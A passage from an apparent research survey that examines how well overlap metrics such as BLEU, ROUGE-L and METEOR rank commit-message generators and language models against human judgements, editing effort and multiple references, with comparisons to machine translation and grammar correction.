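*CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four older generators with six large language models on 1,000 commits from projects that use the Conventional Commits format, in which each message starts with a type such as "feat" or "fix". All the references include both what changed and why, so vague references should matter less here than in most datasets.

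Besides the overlap metrics, the evaluation used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to answer yes-or-no questions about each message without using the reference. The table gives the pass rates for three of these checks: whether the message covers the change, gives a reason, and avoids describing changes that the commit doesn't contain.

| Generator | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Covers the change | Gives a reason | Nothing invented |
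|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen | 3.16 | 11.25 | 8.65 | 9% | 2% | 24% |
| CoRec | 4.14 | 14.89 | 10.56 | 8% | 2% | 35% |
| FIRA | 5.37 | 19.42 | 12.36 | 28% | 1% | 69% |
| KADEL | 0.22 | 6.21 | 1.51 | 9% | 2% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.49 | 17.47 | 21.07 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 16.06 | 21.40 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.85 | 16.17 | 21.57 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.07 | 18.44 | 23.29 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
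| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.68 | 20.09 | 23.24 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.13 | 21.74 | 28.22 | 100% | 94% | 99% |

FIRA, NNGen and CoRec each score higher on BLEU than the same five of the six language models, although only 28% of FIRA's messages cover the change. According to the judge, about three in four of NNGen's messages describe something the commit didn't do, yet its BLEU score is twice GPT-4.1's. The ROUGE-L results are less extreme, but FIRA still scores higher than four of the language models.

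METEOR gives the opposite result, scoring every language model far above every older generator. Part of the reason may be length. In the example from Wan and colleagues, the language model's message lists all the affected files and functions, while the developer's is short. If the reference has ten words, a ten-word candidate that shares three of them has a precision and recall of 0.3, while a 60-word candidate that shares six has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 0.6. Before its penalty for scattered matches, METEOR gives the short candidate 0.30 and the long one 0.40. BLEU uses precision, so it favours the short candidate.

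METEOR's order agrees with the judge's here, but METEOR would also give the long candidate 0.40 if the other 54 words were padding.

There are several reasons to be careful with the judge's figures. DeepSeek-V3 is one of the six language models in the comparison, and Wan and colleagues also used it to select the commits whose messages contain What and Why. The coverage check requires a message to cover all the affected files, which favors the long messages that language models write.

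The judge may also be too hard on terse messages. In a separate random sample of 1,000 messages by developers, it rated only about half as free of invented changes. Developers are unlikely to invent changes that often, and if the judge is marking down their messages unfairly, it is probably also marking down generators that imitate them. But its verdicts mostly agreed with human reviewers' on a sample of 300 messages, and only a very large bias could produce the whole gap between 28% and nearly 100%.

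The comparison was also uneven, because the language models received related bug reports and discussions, while some diffs were too long for the older tools and had to be cut. This makes it harder to tell which model is better at reading a diff, but it matters less for judging the metrics, because they scored the finished messages, and FIRA's were worse whatever the cause.

Among the language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first on all three overlap metrics but fifth on giving a reason. GPT-4.1 came first on giving a reason but fifth on BLEU. The judge's figures differ by only a few percentage points, and Wan and colleagues conclude that researchers still need similarity scores to tell language models apart. The invented example suggests the opposite, because if two systems are valid equally often, only their wording can make their scores differ.

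### A generator that lost on ROUGE-L and won with readers

In CommitSuite a language model did the judging. For an earlier system, people did, and the metrics still gave a different order.

*Only diff is Not Enough* (Li, Faragó and colleagues, 2024) presents the Omniscient Message Generator (OMG), which uses GPT-4 with ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and looking up information, such as bug reports and summaries of the changed code. Human raters scored OMG's messages 30.2% higher on average than the developers' own messages and 71.6% higher than those of earlier generators. But Zeng and colleagues, arguing against reference-based metrics, point out that OMG scored below its baseline on BLEU and ROUGE-L.

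Aguiar, Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Commit Message Generation through a Developer-centric Pairwise Preference Framework*, recalculated the metrics on 355 of OMG's 381 commits, all from Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. Instead of using the rating scale, they had five developers each choose between the messages in 120 pairs, without telling them who or what had written each message.

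The choices were turned into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. If two ratings are R₁ and R₂, the first player should win with this probability:

```
1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ - R₁) / 400))
```

The table shows the ratings for the developers' overall choice beside the metrics, which use a scale from 0 to 1.

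| Message source | Elo | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMG | 1573 | 0.009 | 0.128 | 0.210 |
| Developer | 1465 | – | – | – |
| FIRA | 1444 | 0.011 | 0.314 | 0.205 |
| NNGen | 1118 | 0.005 | 0.247 | 0.136 |

OMG's leads over FIRA and NNGen imply that a developer would choose its message over FIRA's about 68% of the time and over NNGen's 93% of the time. But ROUGE-L ranks OMG last, with about half of NNGen's score and well under half of FIRA's.

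The BLEU figures are weaker evidence because FIRA and OMG differ by only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. All the values are also suspiciously low for B-Norm, the variant Aguiar and colleagues say they used, because its smoothing gives a short message ten points or more for sharing a word or two with its reference. METEOR ranks the models in the right order, but its scores for OMG and FIRA are almost equal.

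Readers also disliked OMG's length. On concision alone, the developers preferred FIRA to OMG, with a win probability of 68%, and their fellow developers' messages to OMG's, with 65%. They still chose OMG overall, because it did much better at covering and explaining the change. ROUGE-L penalises length as readers do, but it doesn't weigh that length against what the extra words say. The panel had only five judges and all the projects were in one language, but the result is consistent with Li and colleagues' own ratings.

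### Changing the references changes the winner

The OMG messages later served as references themselves. Imani, Ahmed and Moshirpour (2024), in *Context Conquers Parameters*, wanted to replace GPT-4 with an open model that a company could run on its own computers. They prompted Meta's Llama 3 70B in two ways, with OMG's ReAct method and with a single prompt that contained all the information. They scored both sets of messages against OMG's and against the developers'.

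| Prompt | BLEU, OMG as reference | ROUGE-L, OMG as reference | BLEU, developer as reference | ROUGE-L, developer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5.20 | 27.22 | 2.29 | 11.92 |
| Single prompt | 11.36 | 31.46 | 1.26 | 10.03 |

The single prompt scores much higher than ReAct when OMG's messages are the references. Against the developers' messages, ReAct scores higher on both metrics, even though the generated messages haven't changed. The order also reverses on METEOR, but the scores against the developers' messages are nearly tied, at 17.47 and 17.39.

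Imani and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the two prompts, so we don't know which order is right. They asked ten practitioners to compare the single prompt's messages with OMG's for 15 commits. The practitioners preferred the single prompt's in 39% of responses and OMG's in 29%, and had no preference in the rest. A researcher who relied only on the developers' references would probably have dropped the single prompt in favour of ReAct before anyone saw its messages.

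### The BLEU variant alone can change the winner

Sometimes the order changes even when the messages and references stay the same. Tao and colleagues ran five generators on the same data and scored them with the three variants of BLEU used in earlier papers, which differ in smoothing and in how they treat capital letters. The table shows the results on the Java dataset whose creators had removed duplicate messages.

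| Generator | B-Moses | B-Norm | B-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDiSum | 1.74 | 15.45 | 5.72 |
| PtrGNCMsg | 0.81 | 12.71 | 4.77 |
| NMT | 1.32 | 9.93 | 3.81 |
| 2017 model | 1.33 | 9.37 | 4.17 |
| NNGen | 3.04 | 9.07 | 5.27 |

NNGen is first under B-Moses, last under B-Norm and second under B-CC. PtrGNCMsg is last under B-Moses and second under B-Norm.

Copying probably explains NNGen's jump. A copied message is usually wrong but occasionally reproduces a long stretch of the reference, and such a match counts for more under B-Moses than under the smoothed B-Norm.

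Reversals also occur between similar models. On the data that Jiang and colleagues collected in 2017, PtrGNCMsg scores higher than their model under B-Moses (35.41 to 34.03) but lower under B-Norm (29.86 to 31.11). PtrGNCMsg's developers followed earlier papers in using B-Moses, but PtrGNCMsg's advantage on this data depends on that choice.

The variants sometimes agree. NNGen came first under all three on the 2017 data and on the Java part of Tao and colleagues' dataset, where it led by at least 1.4 points under each.

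### How large a gap has to be

Many of the differences in these tables are a point or two, and papers have often presented gaps of that size as progress. In *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021) tested whether people can see such improvements. They had 226 people judge short descriptions of code and compared the judgements with differences in metric scores.

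A gap of less than two points did not reliably mean better summaries. For gaps of two to five points, METEOR and chrF became highly reliable, but BLEU calculated over a whole test set did not.

Roy and colleagues studied code summaries, and commit messages may need a different threshold. If theirs is roughly right for commit messages, the PtrGNCMsg comparison above doesn't show which model is better under either variant, because both gaps are under 1.5 points. NNGen's average lead over PtrGNCMsg across the five languages in Tao and colleagues' dataset, 17.82 against 16.74, is also too small. In CommitSuite, FIRA leads the five language models it beats by 2.7 to 3.9 BLEU points, which is in the range where BLEU is unreliable. Those models lead FIRA by at least 8.7 points on METEOR.

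A threshold helps filter out small, noisy differences, but not differences caused by style. FIRA's ROUGE-L lead over OMG is 18.6 points on a 100-point scale, far above any of these thresholds, yet the developers preferred OMG. In the invented example, if messages that match the reference's wording got 90 points instead of 60, Y's lead over X would grow from 3.9 to 10.2 even though the messages stayed the same. A large gap is therefore better evidence of a difference in quality when the systems write in a similar style.

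### The same failure in machine translation

This had already happened in machine translation. *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) looked at the 2005 round of an evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. The Arabic-to-English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU.

In one sentence of that entry, an Iranian minister "will not attend" a conference, where a reference had "would boycott". The system that came second on BLEU garbled the same sentence and left out that he was staying away. The two translations had similar numbers of matching n-grams, but two judges gave the first 5 and 4 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, and the garbled one 3 and 2.

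Callison-Burch and colleagues also showed why BLEU can't separate such cases. BLEU counts matching n-grams wherever they occur, so you can cut a translation between any two neighbouring words that don't match a reference as a pair, then shuffle the pieces without losing a match. An 18-word translation with ten matching word pairs splits into eight pieces, so at least 8! = 40,320 versions score the same or higher, and most of them are nonsense.

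English speakers had produced the entry that BLEU underrated by choosing among machine-made phrases and editing the result. The other six entries were fully automatic statistical systems trained on the same texts, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in the judges' scores for meaning across those six, but only 14% when the edited entry was included. These percentages come from very few systems, but they fit the idea that BLEU can rank systems of one kind and still fail when a different kind is included.

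To test this, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial translation program based on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems on French-to-English text from the European Parliament. They trained one statistical system on all their data and the other on a 64th of it. They chose the second because its BLEU score was close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU vastly underestimated the quality of Systran's translations.

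Unlike Systran, the statistical systems had learned from the same collection of parliamentary texts that supplied the references. FIRA differs from the language models in the commit message comparisons in much the same way, since only FIRA learned specifically to imitate developers' messages.

Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system, tuning its settings, and comparing systems that use similar strategies. They advised against using it to compare systems with radically different strategies, and suggested that it might be worth having human judges re-evaluate ideas that had failed to raise BLEU.

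### Which conclusions about commit messages this weakens

These results cast doubt on any claim that an older generator beats a language model because it has a higher BLEU or ROUGE-L score. The two use radically different strategies, and in both the OMG study and its repeat with Elo ratings, people preferred the system with the lower ROUGE-L score. A language model that beats the older tools on these metrics is not necessarily the best language model either. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat them in CommitSuite, but the judge found its messages no better than those of its rivals.

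Small improvements among the older generators are also doubtful, especially for the five without human evaluation (LogGen, NMT, CoDiSum, PtrGNCMsg and CoreGen). CoDiSum, for example, is first by 2.7 points under B-Norm in the table above but second to a copying program under B-Moses.

NNGen's win over the 2017 neural model is better supported, because it also held under all three BLEU variants on both the original and the cleaned data. Human raters agreed with this ranking, but they were scoring similarity to the developer's message, so the win doesn't show that NNGen's copied messages are more useful.

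Some studies compare versions of one language model, for example by adding bug reports or related code to the prompt. These comparisons are closer to the uses that Callison-Burch and colleagues approved. But a new prompt can still change the length and phrasing of the messages, and changing the references reversed the ranking of Imani and colleagues' two prompts for the same Llama model.

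## Why do studies disagree about how well these metrics match human judgement?

Published correlations between METEOR and people's reactions to commit messages range from about zero to 0.75. Most of the spread comes from differences in study design. Some researchers had people compare a generated message with the developer's, others had them judge it against the diff, and one group measured how much people edited it. The messages also came from very different generators.

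Besides the ratings from Tao and colleagues and from Zeng and colleagues, there are three sets of human data. *ATOM* (2019) presents a generator that either writes a message with a neural model or reuses an old one, and the paper includes a human evaluation. *Correlating Automated and Human Evaluation of Code Documentation Generation Quality* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports ratings from 24 people, 15 of them professional developers. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Commit Message Generation* (Tsvetkov, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024), a study done for the software company JetBrains, examines how people edit generated messages.

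| Study | Messages | What people did | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 100 from older generators | Rated similarity to the reference | Spearman: B-Moses 0.20, B-Norm 0.62, B-CC 0.54 |
| Dey and colleagues | The same 100 | The same ratings | Spearman: METEOR 0.75, Log-MNEXT 0.83 |
| *ATOM* | 100 commits, three older generators | Rated similarity to the reference | Pearson: BLEU 0.06 to 0.21 |
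| Hu and colleagues | 200 commits, three older generators | Judged the message against the diff | Pearson: METEOR about 0.7 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 400 from language models | Judged the message against the diff | Spearman for What: BLEU 0.08, METEOR 0.42 |
| Tsvetkov and colleagues | GPT-4 messages for 15 commits, plus synthetic ones | Edited the message | Spearman: BLEU −0.17, METEOR 0.04 |

Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, so a few extreme scores can change it a lot. In the last row, a good similarity metric should get a negative figure, because a message closer to what people want should need less editing.

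### What the raters compared

Tao and colleagues drew their 100 messages from those on which the three BLEU variants disagreed strongly. Three programmers rated from 0 to 4 how similar each message was to the developer's. The programmers agreed closely, with a Kendall correlation above 0.8 between any two. B-Norm matched their ratings best, so Tao and colleagues recommend it.

These raters, like those in Jiang and colleagues' 2017 study, had to use the developer's message as the standard, so their ratings can't show that it is a good standard.

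The rating scale is also partly defined by word overlap. A 1 means that the texts share few tokens and differ in meaning, and a 3 means that they differ in only a few tokens. In *ATOM*, a 0 means that they share no tokens. A rater following that rule would give "Add h2o_hosts" a 0 against "missing import", although two raters in an earlier study scored that pair 6 or 7 out of 7.

Tao and colleagues' selection would also have excluded this pair. All three BLEU variants give a score at or near zero to a message that shares no tokens with its reference, so their scores hardly differ. The sample therefore leaves out the valid messages that overlap metrics score lowest.

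For code summaries, the question raters are asked matters a great deal. Robinson and Kummerfeld found that METEOR agreed much better with ratings of similarity than with ratings of overall quality.

Some newer evaluations mix the two designs. Xiong and colleagues asked raters how well a message covered the change and explained the reason for it, but showed them the developer's message along with the diff. A rater who has just read the developer's message may mark down a candidate that makes a different valid point.

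But the question raters were asked can't fully explain the disagreement, because Hu and colleagues' raters judged messages against the diff and METEOR still matched their judgements well. Six people saw each diff with four unlabelled messages, one from the developer and three from generators. They rated the messages on qualities such as usefulness and adequacy, which is how much of the diff's important content a message carries.

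Hu and colleagues report that METEOR correlates with human ratings at 0.7, and they compare this with a correlation of about 0.8 between raters. But the 0.8 comes from the half of their study on code comments. For the adequacy of commit messages, the correlation between raters is 0.76, which makes METEOR look almost as good as a human rater.

That comparison unfairly favors METEOR because Hu and colleagues compared individual raters with each other, but compared METEOR with the average rating, which contains less random error. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.76, one rater's scores should correlate at about 0.85 with the average of five others.

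### Two results from the same 100 messages

Dey and colleagues reused Tao and colleagues' messages and ratings to test which features of a metric make it agree better with human raters. Removing punctuation raised METEOR's correlation with the ratings from 0.748 to 0.807, and lowercasing the text raised ROUGE-L's from 0.728 to 0.799. Matching stems and synonyms helped less, raising METEOR's correlation from 0.707 to 0.748.

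Log-MNEXT is METEOR-NEXT, a later version of METEOR, with the steps that had helped added and the penalty for identical messages dropped. Most of the gain comes from removing punctuation, which raises METEOR-NEXT's score from 0.761 to 0.822. Dropping the penalty can therefore account for only about 0.01 of Log-MNEXT's 0.831.

Dey and colleagues chose these steps because they raised the correlation on the 100 messages, then tested Log-MNEXT on the same messages, so the correlation would probably be lower on new data. Even without this problem, with a sample of 100 the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.88. Dey and colleagues plan to collect a larger dataset.

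Log-MNEXT also ranks the generators differently from BLEU. On the Java part of Tao and colleagues' dataset, NNGen, which copies old messages, scores highest on all three BLEU variants. On Log-MNEXT it scores lowest of the three generators tested, at 7.4 compared with 10.7 for the neural model NMT.

On the same messages and ratings, Tao and colleagues report 0.20 for BLEU without smoothing, whereas Dey and colleagues report 0.705, slightly higher than their figure for either smoothed variant.

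Studies may disagree because their software computes BLEU differently. Without smoothing, every message that shares no 4-gram with its reference scores zero, so these messages all tie. But some programs, including NLTK's BLEU function, return a tiny positive number instead, which is larger when the longest run of shared tokens is longer. Spearman's coefficient depends only on the order of the scores, so a difference between two tiny numbers counts as much as any other.

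The zeros also make BLEU do worse than ROUGE-L and METEOR when researchers compare scores with ratings of single messages, because there is no pooling to hide the zeros.

Zero scores probably explain much of why BLEU matched human judgement so poorly (0.08) in Zeng and colleagues' study. They used Hugging Face's Evaluate library, whose BLEU has no smoothing by default. Without smoothing, a generated message scores zero unless it shares four tokens in a row with the developer's message, and language models seldom produce such a match. Zeng and colleagues also blame the fact that BLEU was designed to score whole test sets.

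### Useless messages and near copies

METEOR doesn't have the problem with zeros, yet it matched human judgement better in Hu and colleagues' study (a Kendall correlation of about 0.5) than in Zeng and colleagues' (0.31). In both studies, people judged messages against the diff.

Poor references explain part of this gap. Hu and colleagues excluded 18 of their 200 references because raters had given them low marks. When Zeng and colleagues kept only the commits with good references, METEOR's Kendall correlation rose to 0.38.

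The choice of generators may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Older generators often produced either useless text or a near copy of the developer's message. In Hu and colleagues' data, the overlap scores cluster around 0.1 and 1.0. Useless text gets low scores and low human ratings, while a near copy of a good reference gets high ones, so an overlap metric looks accurate.

A few exact copies of the reference can raise a metric's correlation with human ratings. Suppose that eight messages have a METEOR score of 0.1 or 0.3 and a rating of 1 or 3, with every combination equally common. The correlation among them is zero, so the metric doesn't help to judge them. Adding two exact copies, each with a score of 1 and a rating of 4, raises Pearson's coefficient to 0.64 and Spearman's to 0.56.

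Hu and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for messages with bad ratings (2 or less), good ratings (4 or more) and ratings in between, which allows a partial test. The table shows the Pearson correlations with adequacy.

| Metric | Bad | In between | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| BLEU | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Some drop in correlation within each group is automatic, because the messages have similar ratings and a metric has smaller differences to detect. If ratings followed a bell curve, each group held a third of the messages, and METEOR were equally accurate at every rating with an overall correlation of 0.7, its correlation would be about 0.46 in the bad and good groups and 0.23 in the middle group.

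METEOR's actual figure is much lower than that for the bad messages and higher for the good ones. This fits the idea that METEOR does well largely because of near copies, which would mostly be in the good group. But most messages in the study got low ratings, so the groups weren't the same size and the calculation is only a rough guide.

The evaluation in *ATOM* looks like a counterexample. It used older generators and human ratings of similarity, both of which should favour overlap metrics. Yet within each generator's messages, BLEU's correlation with the ratings was only 0.06 for NMT, 0.17 for NNGen and 0.21 for ATOM.

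However, that evaluation had few near copies. The data contained no duplicate commits, and only 6% to 10% of each generator's messages got the top mark, compared with 24% in Jiang and colleagues' 2017 study. BLEU scores of zero could also explain the low correlations, since the formula in the paper has no smoothing. The result therefore neither refutes nor strongly supports the explanation.

Zeng and colleagues provide a better test of a simpler version of this explanation, in which only a wide range of quality matters. Their sample included deliberately poor messages, which widened the range, but METEOR still reached only 0.42. Adding poor messages doesn't create near copies of the reference at the other end of the scale. Agreement with human judgement may depend instead on how widely messages vary in their closeness to the reference.

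A wide range of quality helped even less for the Why of a message. METEOR, again the best metric, reached only 0.27 even on the commits with good references. Zeng and colleagues had selected these references for their What, and many may give no reason, in which case a similarity metric can't score a message higher for giving one.

The change in generators is a plausible cause of the gap, but the evidence doesn't establish it, because the studies also differ in their raters, references, programming languages and metric versions. To settle the question, researchers would need to have the same people rate messages from old and new generators for the same commits, then calculate the correlation for each generator separately. None of the studies in the first table did this.

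### Single messages, whole systems and outliers

Researchers also can't tell from message-level correlations whether a metric will rank generators correctly, because random errors cancel in averages. In the *ATOM* evaluation, BLEU hardly correlated with the ratings of single messages but ranked the three generators in the same order as the raters did. ATOM came first with a BLEU of 10.23 and an average rating of 1.75, followed by NNGen with 8.81 and 1.59, and NMT with 6.17 and 1.32.

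Hu and colleagues' data show the opposite. METEOR correlated well with ratings of single messages but put the best generator last:

| Generator | METEOR | Adequacy (1 to 5) | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtrGNCMsg | 11.94 | 2.71 | 2.46 |
| NNGen | 14.03 | 2.61 | 2.30 |
| 2017 model | 12.99 | 2.46 | 2.15 |

PtrGNCMsg, which can copy names from the diff, wrote less fluent messages than the other generators, but raters judged that its messages described more of the change. If a metric undervalues that kind of message, its errors all lower one generator's score and don't cancel out. The differences in ratings are small and there are only three generators, so either study's result could be due to chance.

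Translation researchers have many more systems to compare, but their correlations can mislead too. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the 2019 round of the annual translation competition. It looked for outliers, systems much better or worse than the rest, by comparing each system's distance from the median human score with the typical distance, which a few extreme systems hardly affect.

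The competition had 22 English-to-German systems, two of them outliers. Removing the outliers lowered BLEU's Pearson correlation with human scores from 0.97 to 0.81. For YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source text, the correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Almost any metric can give a terrible system a low score, and doing so greatly raises its Pearson correlation.

An outlier can also make a metric look worse. In Gujarati-to-English translation, most metrics scored one poor system too highly, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation with human judgement from 0.83 to 0.97. Correlations computed on only a few systems are unstable even without outliers. Among German-to-English systems, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems that people ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four.

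Mathur and colleagues also compared systems in pairs, which is closer to how researchers use BLEU. When the difference in BLEU was statistically significant but less than three points, human raters saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. For gaps of three to five points, this was still true of about a quarter. When the difference in BLEU was not significant, the raters preferred one system in half of the pairs.

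Near copies affect message-level correlations much as terrible systems affect system-level ones, so a single correlation at either level may reflect a few easy cases.

### What editing effort measures

Tsvetkov and colleagues wanted to predict how much JetBrains users would change a generated message before saving it, without releasing every new version of the generator. JetBrains doesn't store the edited messages, for privacy reasons, so they built a web application that shows a diff and a GPT-4 message. Eight JetBrains researchers and three PhD students were asked to edit the message until it was good enough to publish, which produced 57 edits of messages for 15 Python commits.

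They measured editing effort by edit distance, here the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn the generated message into the edited one. They then scored the generated message against edited versions of other messages for the same commit, kept the best score, and correlated it with the edit distance.

| Metric | Spearman correlation with editing effort |
|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.74 |
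| Edit similarity | −0.36 |
| BERTScore | −0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.26 |
| BLEU | −0.17 |
| chrF | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.04 |

Edit distance seems to match human judgement far better than the other metrics, but the comparison also uses edit distance to measure that judgement. The generated messages averaged 636 characters, the edited ones 282 and the developers' originals 204. Cutting a message from 636 characters to 282 takes at least 354 deletions, whichever words the editor keeps.

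Suppose two generated messages have 900 and 400 characters, and all the edited messages have 280. The longer one needs at least 620 changes and the shorter one at least 120, whether the 280 characters come from the message's own editor or from somebody else's edit. The distance to a message's own edited version and the distance to other edited messages therefore both rise with the length of the generated message, and they would correlate even if the metric measured only length.

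Edit similarity, which divides edit distance by the length of the longer text, correlates only about half as strongly. Tsvetkov and colleagues also attribute edit distance's high correlation to length, and recommend the metric only where generated messages are much longer than the references. They didn't include message length by itself among the nine metrics they tested, and it might have predicted the effort about as well as edit distance did.

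Most of the data is also synthetic. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 599 of the 656 pairs of generated and edited messages, using the human edits as examples. For some pairs it imitated an editor, and for others it took an edited message and wrote a longer one that might have come before it.

The result depends on the synthetic texts. Each commit had only one real generated message, and people's edits of it count towards editing effort, so they can't serve as independent references for it. Every comparison with an independent reference therefore includes at least one text by GPT-4 Turbo. The sample is also smaller than 656, because there is one data point per generated message. The published p-values fit a sample of roughly 115, close to the total of 119 generated messages (15 real and 104 reconstructed).

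Tsvetkov and colleagues conclude that real users may react differently from raters in controlled studies. But the people who edited messages for their own study also worked in a controlled setting, and none of them left a message unchanged. In a month of logs from JetBrains's Python editor, users saved 78% of the generated messages unedited. Tsvetkov and colleagues excluded the unedited messages from their comparison with the logs because the users may not have cared enough to edit them.

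Editing effort is also an imperfect measure of quality. Deleting a correct but unnecessary paragraph can count as 300 changes, though it takes seconds. Correcting `setVertices` to `setIndices` counts as only four, although the wrong name would mislead later readers. The near-zero figures for METEOR and chrF mean that these metrics don't predict how much people will shorten a wordy GPT-4 message, which doesn't contradict the finding that METEOR tracked ratings of older generators.

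### Does a higher score help readers?

Ratings and edits both measure what people think of a text. In *A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization*, Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues (2020) tested whether the text helps people understand the code. They used short descriptions of Java methods, not commit messages. The 45 participants, mostly undergraduates, each saw ten methods, some with a human-written summary and some with a machine-written one, and answered questions such as what would happen if a certain value changed. Graders marked the answers from 1 to 5.

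Participants given human-written summaries averaged 3.52 and those given machine-written ones averaged 3.40, a small but statistically significant difference. Among the machine-written summaries, the Spearman correlation between metric score and answer correctness was 0.14 for BLEU and 0.15 for ROUGE.

The participants' own ratings of the summaries were no better at predicting the correctness of their answers, with a correlation of −0.02. If this holds for commit messages, even a metric that agreed perfectly with raters might not identify the messages that help readers most.

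However, a simpler reason to expect low correlations here is that participants could see the whole method and answer many questions from the code alone, so even a very good summary could add little. A commit message that gives the reason for a change may help more, because readers often can't find that reason in the code.

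## Do more references, or better ones, repair the score?

Extra references raise the scores of valid texts and usually bring a metric closer to human ratings. But the gains shrink quickly, because there are usually far more valid texts than anyone can write down as references. Who writes the references also matters. In one translation experiment, scoring against four references ranked systems less accurately than scoring against a single reference whose writer had deliberately avoided the usual phrasing.

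### How several references enter a score

BLEU pools the references, so a candidate can match n-grams from several of them. Its brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the candidate. METEOR and BERTScore score the candidate against each reference separately and keep the highest score. ROUGE-L was designed to do the same, although some ROUGE programs average the scores.

In the earlier example, a commit deletes unreachable code, and the developer wrote "Remove dead code ." Suppose a second developer describes the same commit as "Remove unused code ." The table shows each score with one reference and then with both (METEOR is the 2005 version, matching only identical words).

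| Candidate | B-Norm | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unused code . | 50.0 → 100 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 0.64 → 0.99 |
| Remove dead link . | 50.0 → 50.0 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.64 → 0.64 |
| Delete unreachable branch . | 31.9 → 31.9 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.125 → 0.125 |

The second reference breaks the tie between "Remove unused code ." and the wrong message, "Remove dead link .", but "Delete unreachable branch .", which is also correct, still comes last. Adding a third reference, "Delete unreachable code .", would only raise that message to a tie with the wrong one on all three metrics.

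Pooling references can also raise the score of a wrong message. If the second developer had written "Delete unused code in link parser .", the B-Norm score of "Remove dead link ." would rise from 50.0 to 53.7, because "dead" would match one reference and "link" the other. Its ROUGE-L score would not change.

### Why coverage grows slowly

In an earlier example, 60% of developers name the changed code, 25% describe the new behaviour and 15% give the reason, and all three kinds of message are valid. Under exact matching, a generator that always writes one kind scores a point if at least one of M references is of that kind. If a share p of developers write that kind, the chance of scoring is 1 − (1 − p)^M.

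| What the generator writes | 1 reference | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the changed code | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Always describes the new behaviour | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Always gives the reason | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Varies in the same proportions as developers | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

A fair metric would score all four generators equally. But even with only three valid messages, adding a second reference widens the gap between the first and third rows from 0.45 to 0.56. The gap is still 0.43 with five references and 0.20 with ten.

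Researchers have measured real sets of valid outputs in grammar correction, where a program corrects sentences written by people learning English. The usual score is F0.5, which combines the precision and recall of individual edits, with more weight on precision. For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) had ten people correct the same 50 student essays. One sentence began "To put it in the nutshell", and no two people corrected it identically.

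Bryant and Ng then scored each person's corrections as they would a program's, using other people's corrections as references. For each sentence, the scoring software used the reference that gave the best result. The table compares people's average score with that of CAMB, the best program in a 2014 competition.

| References | People | CAMB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.91 | 28.22 |
| 2 | 56.68 | 37.77 |
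| 5 | 67.33 | 48.17 |
| 9 | 72.58 | 53.47 |

The second reference added almost 11 points to the human score, and the ninth added one point. Since even people could not get near 100, Bryant and Ng suggest dividing a program's score by the human score for the same number of references. With nine references, CAMB would then get 74%.

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, object that missing references don't lower all scores by the same proportion. Some errors have only one or two possible corrections. In Bryant and Ng's data, people scored just under 90 on subject-verb agreement with nine references, but much lower on word choice. A program that fixes only errors with few possible corrections therefore loses little from missing references, and rescaling doesn't remove its advantage.

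Choshen and Abend collected corrections of 52 short sentences from online workers, then estimated how many valid corrections the workers had not produced, using a statistical method developed to estimate how many gene variants are still undiscovered. They estimated that the average sentence had about 1,351 valid corrections. Only about nine of these were common enough for at least one person in a hundred to write them, and those nine made up 58% of what people would write.

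A perfect program that varied its corrections as people do would exactly match one of 20 references only about half the time, and a 21st reference would raise that rate by about 0.4 percentage points. The figure of 1,351 is an extrapolation, and some of the rare corrections may be wrong, although raters accepted even the rarest 78% of the time.

Choshen and Abend also show why sparse references encourage timid programs. Suppose a program suspects that a phrase is wrong. Leaving the phrase alone pays off if the suspicion is mistaken, and changing it pays off only if the new wording is valid and also appears in the references. The program does better by leaving the phrase alone when:

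```
P(its correction is valid) × coverage < 1 − P(the phrase is wrong)
```

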